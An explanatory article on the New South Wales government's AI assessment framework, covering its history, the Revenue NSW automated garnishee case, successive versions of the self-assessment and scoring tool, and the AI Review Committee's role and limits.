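# The NSW AI Assurance Framework: how New South Wales government agencies assess their AI projects

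## Where the framework came from and whom it binds

The NSW AI Assurance Framework is the procedure that departments and other government agencies in New South Wales (NSW), Australia's most populous state, use to assess the risks of their own artificial intelligence projects. Since 2024 its official name has been the AI Assessment Framework. In a self-assessment, the agency answers a fixed set of questions about the system it wants to use, such as what data goes in and which decisions the output will influence. The answers lead to a risk rating, and the agency must address the risks it has identified. If the risk is high enough, the agency must also take the project to the AI Review Committee, a panel of outside experts and public servants that gives advice. Agencies have had this duty since March 2022. Digital NSW, the digital arm of the state's Department of Customer Service, administers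 the scheme.

### The AI Strategy and the AI Ethics Policy

The government drafted principles for AI before it had a way to check that agencies followed them. In late November 2019, it invited academics, legal experts and officials to a summit on a planned AI strategy and asked for comments on the draft principles. According to *NSW holds AI Thought Leaders Summit* (Bushell-Embling, 2019), the participants generally agreed with the principles but wanted an "assurance and review mechanism" to go with them.

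The strategy came out on 4 September 2020, according to the government release reprinted in Tribune International's *First NSW AI Strategy to Make Life Easier for Citizens* (2020). It was some months late because the government had wanted more time to consult on "complex issues", according to iTnews' *NSW govt unveils first AI strategy*. The November 2020 edition set out five themes (NSW Government, 2020). Building public trust meant telling people how agencies use AI and giving them a way to question the results. Digital uplift covered skills in the public service, and building data capability covered the quality, security and bias of data. The other two themes were procurement, and innovation and collaboration with companies, universities and the community.

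Each theme ended in a table of actions with deadlines. The framework began as one line in the table on data, which required the Department of Customer Service to develop an assurance mechanism for AI projects under A$5 million by the last quarter of 2021. The next line, with the same deadline, committed the department to adding AI requirements to the ICT Assurance Framework, the existing check on larger technology projects. The department announced the mechanism for smaller projects on time, in December 2021. The NSW Department of Customer Service's *Answers to Questions on Notice* (2024), which Parliament received in April of that year, describe the work on the ICT Assurance Framework as still under way.

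With the strategy came the AI Ethics Policy, which bound all public servants and contained five principles. The NSW Agency for Clinical Innovation's *National and state requirements* puts their force bluntly: agencies "cannot breach" them. Bushell-Embling's report of the 2019 summit gives their content as it stood in draft:

- Community benefit: the use of AI should lead to the best result for citizens and shed light on how decisions are made.
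- Fairness: agencies should have safeguards against biased or poor-quality data.
- Privacy and security: agencies must use data safely, and in line with privacy and data-sharing rules, so that citizens can have confidence in AI projects.
- Transparency: citizens must be able to question and challenge outcomes that rest on AI.
- Accountability: people must always be able to review and intervene in what an AI system does, and the final decision stays with organisations and individuals.

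The strategy also promised that AI would not make "unilateral decisions" affecting citizens or their human rights, and that anyone affected by a decision AI had informed would have access to a quick review.

At first agencies had only a user guide to help them apply all this. A later edition of Digital NSW's *Strategy Overview*, which summarises the strategy, changes the words "User Guide" in the 2020 text to "Assurance Framework". The framework seems to have replaced the guide, and it required agencies to complete an assessment instead of only giving them guidance.

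### The Revenue NSW case

On 29 November 2021 the NSW Ombudsman, who independently investigates complaints about state agencies, sent Parliament a special report on automated decisions in government. An attached case study, *Annexure A* (2021), dealt with Revenue NSW, which collects the state's revenue and unpaid fines.

Revenue NSW can recover a fine through a garnishee order, which obliges a bank to hand over money from the debtor's account. The debtor gets no prior notice. By 2016 two computer systems handled most of the process. The Fines Enforcement System held the records of people with unpaid fines, and the Debt Profile Report applied pre-programmed business rules to those records to profile each debtor and select the next action. Every night Revenue NSW sent the major banks an electronic file covering thousands of people. It issued 6,905 garnishee orders in the financial year 2010–11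 and more than 1.6 million in 2018–19.

Complaints to the Ombudsman rose with the numbers. Some people, including welfare recipients with no other income, had found their accounts empty. At first neither they nor the Ombudsman knew that Revenue NSW had automated the process.

Under the Fines Act 1996, only the Commissioner of Fines Administration, or a delegate or other person whom the Commissioner authorises, can make a garnishee order. That person must first be satisfied that the Act allows enforcement against the debtor, and then has a discretion whether to make the order. Senior counsel advised the Ombudsman that between early 2016 and March 2019 no authorised person had gone through any reasoning to satisfy themselves of this, or had exercised the discretion. The process was therefore unlawful, and would have been even if the rules had picked the right debtor every time.

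Revenue NSW changed the system in stages under pressure from the Ombudsman. In August 2016 it began leaving a minimum amount in each account. In September 2018 it added a machine-learning model to identify vulnerable people and exclude them from the process. In March 2019 it added a final step in which a staff member approved the orders in bulk when a summary report showed all green lights. Counsel doubted that this was enough, since a person who approves orders because of a green light may not have formed the view that the Act requires. The Ombudsman had suggested that Revenue NSW get expert legal advice on the system, and commissioned counsel's opinion only after learning that it had never done so.

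News reports in 2021 treated that opinion as the Ombudsman's finding, but the Ombudsman did not reach a formal conclusion until 2024. According to an NSW Government press release, the Ombudsman found that the system was unlawful from January 2016 to March 2019, and "wrong" from then until March 2022 because staff had not received complete information. Revenue NSW accepted all the recommendations.

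The government announced the AI Assurance Framework less than three weeks after the 2021 report. Bushell-Embling (2021), in *NSW AI Assurance Framework to take effect in March*, covered the announcement on 17 December, and iTnews' *NSW gov AI projects to face new risk regime* discussed the two events together. The framework was probably not a response to the report, because the summit had asked for such a mechanism in 2019 and the strategy had already scheduled its delivery for the quarter in which it arrived. Digital NSW lists the framework among the strategy's achievements, and the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, in *NSW Government Artificial Intelligence Assurance Framework*, called it the strategy's "final component".

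The case may still have influenced the framework less openly, because Revenue NSW belongs to the department that wrote the framework, and the Ombudsman had raised concerns about automation there before March 2019. But the strategy shows no sign of that influence and presents Revenue NSW as a success. Its case study describes how the vulnerability model searched the records of more than 500,000 people with overdue fines, with a stated accuracy above 97%, and in one year kept about 15,000 of them away from garnishee orders. The case study doesn't discuss whether the orders against everyone else were lawful.

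### Circulars, versions and dates

The framework is mandatory under a circular, a written instruction from a department that binds agencies as policy, rather than under an Act of Parliament. An agency that skips its self-assessment therefore departs from government policy, but that alone does not break any statute. Revenue NSW, by contrast, acted unlawfully because it departed from the Fines Act. The Department of Customer Service told Parliament that agencies themselves are responsible for applying the framework to projects under A$5 million and to systems already in operation.

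The circulars are hard to trace. In its 2024 answers the department stated that the framework had been mandatory since March 2022 "under circular DCS-2020-01". That number belongs to a 2020 circular, so either the requirement was based on an instruction from the year of the AI Ethics Policy or the department cited the wrong number. The 2024 circular appears under two numbers. OpenGov Asia printed the framework's statement of purpose with the number DCS-2024-01, while another copy of the same passage has DCS-2024-04. One is presumably an error or a later correction, but it is unclear which from the two copies alone, so anyone citing the instruction would need to check the circular itself. Gliddon (2026), in *NSW govt issues AI Operational Policy*, reported the new 2026 rules as mandatory but gave no circular number.

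The first version took effect on 30 March 2022, according to Hi-Network's *NSW government AI projects face ethics assessment under new assurance framework* (2022). Generative AI, which produces text or images on request, prompted the 2024 revision. Brookes, in *NSW govt to refresh AI framework*, described the concern that the new tools were so easy to use that public servants could miss the risks. In the NSW Government's announcement, *New AI framework upholds safe use of transformative technology*, the responsible minister, Jihad Dib, similarly argued for keeping the safeguards up to date. The revision renamed the framework and, as FST Media's *NSW integrates world-first digital and AI frameworks* reported, built AI assessment into the Digital Assurance Framework, the state's process for checking digital projects above A$5 million. This integration was the second of the two tasks the strategy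 had set for the end of 2021.

In September 2025 the NSW Government set up an Office for AI inside Digital NSW. It gave the office an initial term of two years, saying the technology was changing quickly. A review had recommended such a unit more than a year earlier, according to iTnews' *NSW government unveils new Office for AI*. The office was to put the framework into practice across government and write an operational policy for AI.

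Both followed within a year. A rebuilt framework, which the government had designed with Data61, the data science arm of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, came out in January 2026. The first step is now a short questionnaire about intrinsic risk, the risk that comes from a system's characteristics before safeguards are considered. iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"* reported that existing systems would need no new assessment unless their scope, risk or features had changed greatly.

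The AI Operational Policy was on the government's website by early July 2026. It replaced the AI Ethics Policy and the state's own five principles, and agencies must now follow the national ones, Australia's AI Ethics Principles. Under the policy, as Gliddon's report describes it, each agency must appoint an accountable official to oversee the policy there and deal with the Office for AI. The agency must also arrange governance and assurance for its AI, through existing functions where it can. It must register every AI use case on a central platform, assess it under the framework where the registration process requires it, and refer high-risk and critical-risk cases to the AI Review Committee for advice.

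Registration is the part that has no equivalent in earlier accounts of the scheme. Under the old rules, if an agency never started a self-assessment, there might be no record of its project outside the agency. A complete register would at least show which projects exist, though it would still depend on agencies to report them.

The 2020 strategy appears to be still in place. Its text remained online in August 2026 in Digital NSW's *Strategy Overview*, with progress figures from 2021, and no newer strategy had replaced it there.

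### Who and what falls outside

In 2022 the duty covered projects with "bespoke" AI, as iTnews described them. The main gap was commercial products that agencies used without customising them. Leaving these out made more sense when most government AI was built to order than it did once public servants could paste case files into ready-made chatbots. By April 2024 the department described the duty as covering "procuring, or using" AI systems as well as building them. The 2026 policy requires registration of all AI use cases, and that wording includes any ready-made product an agency uses.

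Local councils have never been required to use the framework. The department told Parliament in 2024 that they were free to use it as guidance, and the 2026 policy is also not mandatory for councils, universities or third-party suppliers. The exemption matters less for suppliers, because an agency that buys a product must still register its own use of it. No similar requirement applies to a council that uses AI on planning applications or a university that uses it on admissions.

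According to Gliddon, the policy's other 2026 exclusion covers ordinary automation and analytics software that follows rules fixed in advance and produces no predictions or recommendations "used to inform or automate decisions". The examples are macros, scripts, deterministic rules-based processes and descriptive analytics.

That exclusion would quite possibly cover the version of Revenue NSW's system that ran from early 2016 to September 2018. It was a rules engine, and the policy excludes "deterministic rules-based processes". But the exclusion has two conditions, and the second fails if the software produces recommendations that automate a decision. The Debt Profile Report profiled debtors and selected which of them would face an order. One could fairly call that selection a recommendation, which the rest of the system then carried out with no person in between. Still, an official who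 wanted to class the system as ordinary automation could cite the policy's own example.

The answer changes after September 2018. The exclusion could not cover the vulnerability model, because it made predictions about people that determined who stayed in the nightly file. Oddly, the policy would apply most clearly to the component that Revenue NSW had added to protect people, while the legal defect lay in the rule-driven process around it. Defining the "use case" as the whole process would raise the question of who was making the orders, but an assessment confined to the model might never raise it.

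After the 2024 report, the Ombudsman, Paul Miller, advised that agencies must involve legal experts in designing any automation, "whether that involves Artificial Intelligence or otherwise" (quoted in the International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudsman tables report “Revenue NSW”*).

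## How an agency assesses an AI project

The government has changed the assessment method twice since 2022. Under the first two versions, officials answered questions about their project and then rated its risk themselves. They still answer questions, but since January 2026 a scoring tool has calculated the rating.

### The 2022 self-assessment

An agency started by naming four "Responsible Officers" with suitable seniority and skills to answer for the project, as Gilbert + Tobin explained at the time. Each took one area: the use of the system's insights or decisions, the outcomes of the project, technical performance, or data governance. Because each area needed a separate officer, a manager keen on a project could not also judge its data. But the rule did not require any of the officers to come from outside the agency.

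According to OpenGov Asia, the team was supposed to use the questionnaire at every major point in a project, starting with the first design work. As it went, the team wrote down its answers and had to decide whether the project should continue and in what form.

The team first set out the benefits it expected, using the government's standard method for planning and tracking them. It then considered the risks and worked through questions grouped under the five principles of the AI Ethics Policy. If a project did not "pass" a question, the team was meant to pause or stop until it had discussed the ethical issue further.

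The NSW Ombudsman's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Assessment Tool* gives a good idea of what this looked like on paper. The Ombudsman's office based the tool on the state's questionnaire and adapted it for its own staff, so some of the wording and all the internal approvals are its own. Staff rate a list of possible harms, such as incorrect advice, misidentification or a misapplied fine, on a five-point scale from insignificant to severe. Most of the other questions are multiple choice, and each answer comes with an instruction:

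| Principle | Question (paraphrased) | Instruction after a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Community benefit | Did the team consider systems without AI? | Do not proceed; discuss with the legal branch |
| Fairness | Do the data reflect the population that the system will affect? | Pause and fix the gaps in the design |
| Privacy and security | Has the team completed a privacy impact assessment? | Pause until it has |
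| Transparency | Can people appeal easily and cheaply against a decision that AI informed? | Pause and set up an appeals process |
| Accountability | Has the team settled who is responsible for use, outcomes, performance and data? | Pause and find out |

For sensitive data, the scale depends on the size of the group the data could identify. A group of more than 50 people falls in the mildest column and a group of fewer than five in the worst, presumably because it is easier to pick out one person in a small group. Systems that act on live data get stricter treatment than those that analyse historical records. If a system can, without human input, make and carry out decisions that harm people's wellbeing, staff must get legal advice before proceeding, then run a pilot and hold a formal review afterwards.

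Another question is whether the project complies with the relevant legislation. If staff answer "unclear", they must pause and get legal advice. Revenue NSW had never taken legal advice on its garnishee system. It would have had to stop at this question unless its staff had confidently answered yes.

The questions about harm concern residual risk, the risk that remains once the planned safeguards are in place. For these and several other questions, staff can answer that the new system is "better than existing systems". On data quality, that answer lets a project go on to a pilot after consultation, whereas a plain "no" would pause it. The exception is reasonable because a flawed tool may still replace something worse, but the team that wants the tool also makes the comparison.

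At the end, the Responsible Officer counted the medium, high and very high risks in each area and chose one of five levels of data controls, from none to very high. A senior officer then approved the assessment, or the agency submitted it to the review committee. Neither Gilbert + Tobin nor the Ombudsman's tool gives a formula for using the counts to decide the outcome. The last page of the Ombudsman's tool includes a question about whether the overall assessment means that the project can go ahead, can go ahead with more safeguards, or needs further investigation.

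Digital NSW has cited EduChat, an AI chatbot for schools, as an example of the process working well. Before the chatbot went live, the project team used the 2022 version of the framework to identify high risks, including risks from conversations about mental health.

### The 2024 revision

Generative AI made it easier to use AI without noticing. Jessica Ho, the director of ICT assurance at Digital NSW, said in an interview about the new version that many people were using AI without realising it. A questionnaire for project teams is of little use to people who don't know they have an AI project to assess.

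The revision designated systems with generative AI as higher risk and attached required controls to the questions. It also added a screening step before the self-assessment. The NSW Government's *The NSW AI Assessment Framework* (2024) lists seven screening questions:

- Does the system make or directly influence an administrative decision with legal or similarly significant effect?
- Does it trigger a real-world action with more than negligible effect?
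- Can it operate, or produce harmful outputs, without a person starting it?
- Is it an in-house tool that uses AI to automate at least one critical step in a decision?
- Did its training involve sensitive information, or could its outputs contain any?
- Could its failure or misuse harm an individual or group?
- Does it fail to explain its outputs in a way that laypeople can follow and experts can assess?

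A single yes made the project potentially "elevated risk", which added mitigations throughout the assessment. An agency that was unsure had to assume the answer was yes. Read literally, the question about failure and misuse applied to nearly every system that deals with the public, so the screening probably exempted few harmless projects from the full process.

Two of the examples, automated decisions on issuing infringements and "automating a decision tree for fines administration", come from the same field as the Revenue NSW case. A decision tree can be a set of handwritten rules, so the 2024 version pointed agencies towards the kind of system that the AI Operational Policy of 2026 may exclude as ordinary rule-based automation.

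After applying the required controls, the agency confirmed the highest residual risk for each of the five principles. According to OpenGov Asia and *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025), these ratings determined whether the project could proceed unchanged or had to be changed, halted or sent to the committee. According to Bateman's Digital NSW slides, *NSW Digital Journey* (2025), the Responsible Officers had to complete the assessment themselves or confirm the result, and the agency had to keep it in its records system.

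The NSW Department of Customer Service's *AI Assessment Framework Guidance* (2024) suggests making executives accountable for approving a project's risk tier and treatment plan, and for accepting any risk that remains after treatment. Managers would do the work, and the product owner, who develops the system, would only be consulted. The guidance also recommends that any system of medium risk or above have an incident response plan and a tested appeals process that includes a human.

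### Why the Office for AI replaced it

Daniel Ward, who advises on AI risk in the Office for AI, described problems with the assessment in an interview with Digital NSW. He said it could take "upwards of 40 hours", whatever the project, and needed a lot of specialist input, which was a particular burden on low-risk projects. It was also too subjective, because agencies rated their own level of risk.

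CSIRO's *Building Trust in Government AI*, which describes the redesign, adds that assessments of this kind sometimes gave inconsistent results for similar uses of AI. Specialists got involved too early or too often. Agencies also ran their privacy, cybersecurity and procurement reviews separately, which duplicated some of the work.

Ward said that the new assessment takes 15 minutes. The NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework* describes the change as "from days to less than 30 minutes". Ward didn't explain where the 40-hour figure came from, and neither he nor the government gave measured times for real projects. The comparison is also uneven, because the short times seem to cover only the initial questions, and a risky project must still go through privacy, legal and security reviews that take far longer. The new tool probably does save time on low-risk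 projects, but with a high-risk project the agency mostly finds out sooner which reviews it needs.

### The 2026 version

The new assessment came out as an Excel workbook with four sections. Digital NSW's *NSW Artificial Intelligence Assessment Framework* (2024), a web page since updated for the new version, takes users through them in order. In the first section, an agency confirms that it has the right expertise involved and records the system's purpose and the responsible officer. In the second, it answers 16 questions, which Ward said cover matters such as the system's autonomy, the data it uses and the decisions it makes or influences. CSIRO describes them as yes/no questions about context.

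The workbook then produces a risk level and a list of mandatory checks, which may include a privacy impact assessment, a human rights impact assessment or a cybersecurity review. Ward named three levels (low, medium and high), and Digital NSW's page also lists a critical level.

The third section is a "deep dive" that draws on a bank of 349 focus questions. The tool selects the questions that fit an agency's earlier answers, so no agency should have to answer them all. It also links them to risks, suggested treatments and legal requirements. Ward described this section as a closer look at riskier projects. But Digital NSW calls it "optional but recommended" on its page, so an agency with a high-risk project could apparently complete the assessment without it. The agency would still have to carry out the mandatory checks from the second section.

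Behind the questions, CSIRO sorts risk into ten dimensions. Three of them are intrinsic: the purpose and domain of the system, whether any harm would be irreversible, and who is affected and how vulnerable they are. The other seven depend on design:

- autonomy, and whether a human can override the system
- the sensitivity of the data and how the system processes them
- whether people can get redress and errors can be corrected
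- how mature the system is
- control and transparency
- security and operating conditions
- how directly the output leads to a decision

Better design can reduce the risk on these seven but cannot remove the intrinsic part. CSIRO separates them so that specialists in the project's field, such as health or policing, can ask whether the agency should pursue the project at all, while technical staff work on making it safer.

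None of the ten dimensions covers a project's benefits, which the 2022 process considered first. Ward said the office wanted to add material later on weighing costs against benefits.

The tool uses four layers of logic to turn the answers into a rating. CSIRO uses several layers because fixed rules are consistent but can miss context, and badly set thresholds make scores unreliable.

1. The intrinsic-risk layer looks at the task. CSIRO treats tasks as high risk by default if they inherently involve health, safety or fundamental rights, or if the harm could be irreversible.
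2. The pattern-matching layer looks for dangerous combinations, such as sensitive data with no means of redress. Each feature might be acceptable in a different system.
3. The safety-net layer looks for high risks that the first two may have missed, including new patterns of design risk.
4. The scoring layer adds up a total and compares the result with those of the other layers. A mismatch marks the project as an edge case.

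CSIRO's diagram of the tool also includes 32 predefined "critical" use cases but gives only one example, health diagnosis. A project that matches one of these use cases presumably gets a high or critical rating whatever its score, but CSIRO does not state this. It also does not explain which result counts when the score and the rules give different ratings.

CSIRO and the Office for AI also define intrinsic risk somewhat differently. CSIRO defines it as the risk that exists whether AI, ordinary software or a person does the task. Ward defines it as the risk that comes from "the characteristics of the system itself", before mitigations. For example, if a tool cancels welfare payments without a human checking, a wrongful cancellation hurts the recipient just as it would if a person made it, so that risk is intrinsic under both definitions. The lack of a human check is a characteristic of the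 system and would seem to count as intrinsic under Ward's definition, but CSIRO classes autonomy as a design risk.

The difference between CSIRO's and Ward's accounts matters to an agency that wants to lower a high rating. In CSIRO's account, adding a human check reduces the design risk but not the intrinsic risk. In Ward's, it isn't obvious whether the check changes the system's characteristics or is a mitigation that the rating ignores. CSIRO says it avoided asking whether an agency had used a particular safeguard, which should stop agencies from lowering their rating just by ticking boxes. This is hard to do consistently, though, because asking whether people can get redress is very close to asking about a safeguard.

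### Sign-off and reassessment

The agency enters the sign-off in an audit record in the workbook's last section and saves the file in its records system. Any additional risks it found in the deep dive will already be in the workbook's risk register. If the rating is high or critical, the agency must also enter the system in its own AI register and refer it to the AI Review Committee.

The agency must repeat the assessment whenever the system's features, datasets, purpose or decision context changes. The 2026 policy keeps a similar rule, triggered by changes in risk, context or functionality, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper about building legal requirements into operational AI systems. The paper cites the policy's circular as DCS-2026-02, dated 30 July 2026. Agencies now register a project first and answer the 16 questions only if the registration process requires it.

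It is easy to tell that a system needs reassessment when an agency buys a new module or adds a dataset, but harder when the system changes by itself. The NSW Department of Customer Service's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025), which is not mandatory, covers AI agents, software that plans and carries out tasks with little human involvement. It advises agencies to update the risk assessment between the pilot and full use, partly because a system that learns may have changed in the meantime. After launch, an agency can reassess such a change only if someone notices it.

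### The government's chatbot example

The government's announcement of the new version gives the example of a public chatbot that helps people apply for government services. It would receive a high rating because it could collect sensitive personal information and can influence the advice people receive. The rating triggers a privacy impact assessment, cybersecurity and legal reviews, and accessibility requirements. The chatbot would also go to the AI Review Committee.

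The announcement does not include the 16 answers or explain how they led to the rating, so the steps described here are inferred from CSIRO's description. The agency would presumably answer yes to questions about sensitive data and about influence on people's decisions. The first answer belongs under data sensitivity and the second probably under decision directness, both design dimensions. The chatbot's purpose might add intrinsic risk, since some applicants will be vulnerable and could lose a payment or service because of bad advice. The rating could then come from the pattern-matching layer, if it detects this combination, or from a high enough total score.

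If the rating depends on the project's design, the agency could change the rating by changing the design. A chatbot that only explained which form to use, and did not let people type in personal details, might be rated lower.

How much lower depends on whether both reasons are required or one is enough. The government joined them with "and", while iTnews reported that chatbots are automatically high risk if they collect sensitive information "or" influence advice. Under the iTnews version, almost any public chatbot that answers questions about services would have to go to the committee. The government's wording is the better guide to its own example, but it doesn't settle whether one reason would have been enough.

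### How CSIRO tested the tool

CSIRO ran the tool's logic on more than 2,400 AI use cases. Twenty of these, which CSIRO calls a "control group", had a known risk level and came from NSW government projects, examples in the European Union's AI Act and databases of AI incidents. CSIRO reports that the logic "consistently surfaces high-risk cases" and matches the expected results.

It gives no error rates, and it doesn't count the high-risk cases that the tool rated too low or the harmless ones that it rated too high. For the other cases, of which there are more than 2,380, CSIRO describes no independent correct answer, so they can show how the tool behaves across many inputs but not how often it is right. Twenty cases are also very few. Even if they were a random sample and the tool had rated all of them correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as about 14% at the usual 95% confidence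 level.

The reference cases make the test even easier. CSIRO's diagram of the risk dimensions lists the AI Act and incident databases, apparently as sources for the dimensions. A tool built partly from the AI Act's idea of high risk should do well on the Act's examples. CSIRO's Data61 also refined the logic and calibrated the scoring of the tool it tested. That is normal during development and may well have improved the tool, but it means the test was not an independent evaluation.

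### Whether the result is less subjective

The old questionnaire relied only partly on opinion. In the Ombudsman's adaptation, at least, many answers led to a fixed instruction, such as pausing until the team had completed a privacy assessment. The ratings on the five-point scale and the final verdict were subjective, and the 2026 tool no longer leaves either to the agency. An agency can no longer finish the assessment and decide for itself that nothing more is needed. Apolitical's *New South Wales AI Assessment Framework*, a case study that the network for public servants produced with the help of AI, emphasises this change.

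A project team can still decide what to enter. If the chatbot's form never asks about health, one team might answer that the chatbot collects no sensitive information. Another might expect people to type their diagnoses into the chat anyway, and answer that it does. The tool would treat either answer as fact. The first team might avoid several reviews and a referral, which gives a team that is short of time an obvious reason to prefer its answer.

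CSIRO tested whether given answers led to the right rating. These tests do not show whether the new version is more consistent, which would require giving the same project to several teams and comparing their ratings. CSIRO also ran usability tests with agency staff and specialists. It reports less fatigue and more clarity, but gives no figures and does not mention comparing ratings between teams.

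The government claims only that the method is *less* subjective, which seems fair, because an answer about data is easier to check than a rating. An auditor can establish from the chat logs that people entered their diagnoses, but it is much harder to prove that a risk someone called "moderate" was really "major". Someone still has to go back and check, however, and the first account of the system comes from the agency that wants to use it. Digital NSW's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page continues, accurately, to call the framework a "self-assessment framework".

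## How risky projects reach the AI Review Committee

The AI Review Committee lets people outside an agency review its self-assessment. Agencies have to send the committee only some of their assessments, and each version of the framework has had a different rule about which ones.

### The referral rules

| Version | What agencies must refer | What the rule depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Every project above A$5 million or paid for by the Digital Restart Fund, and any other project with mid-range or higher risk | Cost, funding or residual risk |
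| 2024 | Projects with high or very high risk | Residual risk |
| 2026 | Systems that the scoring tool rates high or critical | The tool's rating, which starts from intrinsic risk |

The Digital Restart Fund, a state fund for digital projects, was worth A$2.1 billion when the government announced the framework, according to iTnews. In 2022 a project had to go to the committee if it was expensive enough, however low its risk, or if its residual risk was mid-range or higher. The Department of Customer Service told NSW Parliament in 2024 that the risk rule also covered systems already in operation.

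Bateman's slides show that, under the 2024 version, agencies had to refer any project with high or very high residual risk to the committee, whatever its cost. The NSW Government's announcement said the committee would consider "higher risk" projects above A$5 million, which could be read as exempting smaller ones. Cost affected only how a project was referred. A team whose project was large or had money from the fund got guidance on referral when it registered the project under the Digital Assurance Framework. A team with a smaller project or an existing system had to email the committee's secretariat itself, which it would do only if it knew the rule.

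Mid-range projects no longer had to go to the committee. Bello y Villarino, Weatherall and colleagues (2025) compared the framework with the European Union's AI Act in *Are We Regulating the Right Digital Systems?* They found that these projects still needed an independent risk audit and a pilot before the agency could expand them. The agency also had to consider asking for the committee's review.

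In the 2026 version, referral does not depend on a project's cost. According to Digital NSW, projects that cost more than A$5 million or receive money from the fund instead get an extra central check that the agency has followed the framework.

### How safeguards affect referral

Suppose an agency wants an AI tool to rank applications for emergency housing. The agency would rate the risk as high if there were no safeguards. But it plans to have a caseworker check every ranking and to let applicants appeal, so it rates the residual risk as mid-range. This project would still go to the committee under the 2022 version of the framework, but not under the 2024 version.

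Under the 2024 version, the committee would never see the project, because the agency had already counted the caseworker as an effective safeguard. If the committee had reviewed it, it might have noticed that a caseworker with hundreds of rankings to check would approve most of them without reading the files. Even an honest agency can make this mistake, because people who have designed a safeguard tend to think it will work.

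Member of Parliament Abigail Boyd raised a similar worry about the police, who had told her that they had not tested a facial recognition technology for bias. She asked whether they could simply have assessed it and "ticked it off themselves as being not risky". The department replied in a written answer to NSW Parliament that she should ask the police.

A rule based on risk before safeguards would close this gap, and the 2026 version comes close to one. Promised safeguards should not change the rating of a task rated high risk by default. For other tasks, CSIRO's design risks still count, so the housing agency might lower its score by adding a human check or an appeals process, even though the tool can't verify that the caseworker reads the files.

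The new rule may also not apply to older systems. iTnews understood that existing systems would not need a new assessment unless they had changed greatly. If so, a system that avoided referral in 2024 because of its planned safeguards could keep running without the committee ever reviewing it.

### Whether the 2024 change weakened the scheme

InnovationAus reported that from October 2024 only systems with high residual risk would need external review. Mid-range projects, and large projects whose residual risk was below high, no longer had to go to the committee, which is the basis for the criticism that the change "waters down" the scheme.

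The government presented the revision as a response to generative AI. In Digital NSW's *What's new in the Digital Assurance Framework and AI Assessment Framework*, Jessica Ho said that integrating the two frameworks would let officials consider whether an AI solution was suitable "before we start to build and invest". Laura Christie, the head of Digital NSW, told a hearing of NSW Parliament (2024) that agencies already had to register large projects for the general technology check, so it made sense to ask about AI at the same "front door". A member of the inquiry committee told her that the Ombudsman had doubted whether agencies had properly embedded the framework, and Christie agreed that this had influenced the plan.

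These are good reasons to check AI risks earlier, but they don't explain why mid-range projects should no longer go to the committee. Workload may be a reason, though neither Ho nor Christie gave it. The revision treated generative AI as higher risk just as agencies were taking it up, and having to see every mid-range project as well could have overwhelmed the committee. Christie said the department would review its staffing for the wider assurance process once it knew how much work was coming in.

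The criticism is correct about referral. For any given risk rating, every project that had to go to the committee under the 2024 rule would also have had to go under the 2022 rule, while many that went in 2022 no longer had to. The criticism is less convincing when applied to the whole revision, which added required controls and an earlier check for large projects. Someone independent still had to audit a mid-range project, but the agency no longer had to show it to a standing panel with a range of expertise.

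### Who sits on the committee

In 2021, before the framework existed, the government appointed 11 members to the committee, three more than planned, under the state's chief data scientist, Ian Oppermann. According to iTnews' *NSW govt names inaugural AI committee members*, their tasks included helping to develop the framework. The members came from universities, companies and government, and included Microsoft Australia's national technology officer, the chief data officer of the federal agency Services Australia, and Edward Santow, then Australia's Human Rights Commissioner. The government expected to invite other industry experts for particular cases.

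When the framework took effect in March 2022, the "AI Review Body" that was to receive the riskier assessments did not yet exist, according to Gilbert + Tobin. A statement published by the Liberal Party NSW, then in government, dates the AI Review Committee to 2022.

By March 2024 the state no longer had a chief data scientist. Responsibility for AI policy had moved to Digital NSW in late 2023. Christie told NSW Parliament that the department was reviewing and reappointing the committee's members, as it did about every two years.

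Santow became chair on 3 September 2025, when the government also appointed seven new members. InnovationAus' *NSW government sets up centralised AI office* described him as the committee's first independent convener and counted 16 members. The current list in Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee* has 12 names, and four of them, including Santow, were among the original 11.

Ten of the 12 members come from outside the state government. They include specialists in privacy, cybersecurity, data ethics and machine learning, and the chair of a fertility clinic's board. Three work at the University of Technology Sydney, where Santow and another member, Nicholas Davis, run the same institute. The two state officials are Christie and Rodney Smith, an assistant police commissioner who chairs the police force's AI and biometrics ethics board.

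Having officials on the committee probably helps it give advice that agencies can use, but it also means the committee could have to review a project from a member's own organisation, such as the police. Christie's division both runs the framework and delivers technology platforms for the government. An independent chair helps with these conflicts of interest but can't resolve them alone. Digital NSW's page about the committee doesn't explain whether members step aside in such cases.

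### What the committee can do

An agency sends its completed self-assessment to the AI secretariat, which arranges the review. The committee can then give feedback and recommend ways to reduce the risks. Bello y Villarino and colleagues point out that it cannot stop a project or order changes. The agency's own officers remain responsible for what happens. An overview at the front of Bateman's slides mentions "advisory and suspension authority", but the slide on the committee lists only the power to recommend.

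Under the 2022 version, an agency that rejected a recommendation was supposed to record its decision and reasons, iTnews reported. The record could not stop the project, but it would let an auditor see later what the agency had known. Digital NSW's current page on the committee doesn't mention this duty. It calls the advice "advisory" and says agencies keep "full decision-making authority and accountability".

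For large projects, the committee's advice may have more influence than its legal status suggests. Christie told NSW Parliament that the integrated process would let the government consider AI risks in its investment decisions. An agency that wants money for a project's next stage therefore has a reason to address the committee's concerns. Agencies don't face the same pressure over small projects they fund themselves.

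The public can see who is on the committee, but Digital NSW's page doesn't include the committee's advice or a list or count of the projects it has reviewed. Someone affected by a system therefore can't use the page to find out whether the committee reviewed that system or whether the agency followed the recommendations.

### The first year's reviews

Brookes reported that the committee passed a dozen assessments in its first year, all of which needed changes first. The projects ranged from health and emergency services to a facial matching system for Service NSW, the state's main service agency for the public. That system was meant to speed up checks on people who want to work with children.

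Since the committee could not block a project, "pass" presumably meant that the members were satisfied with the revised assessment. Every project needed changes, which suggests that the review was more than a formality and that the agencies' own assessments had missed something. The changes could have been anything from a clearer privacy notice to a redesign, however. Brookes's figures don't separate small changes from large ones, and the department's 2024 written answers to Parliament don't update the count.

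The 2026 rule could bring many more projects to the committee, since public chatbots like the one in the NSW Government's example are now cheap and common. All 12 members have other jobs or roles, so a large rise in referrals would leave them less time for each project.

### The seatbelt cameras

The seatbelt cameras of Transport for NSW, the state's transport agency, were among the first projects to go to the committee. The Audit Office of NSW's *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026) describes the cameras in detail as an example of good practice.

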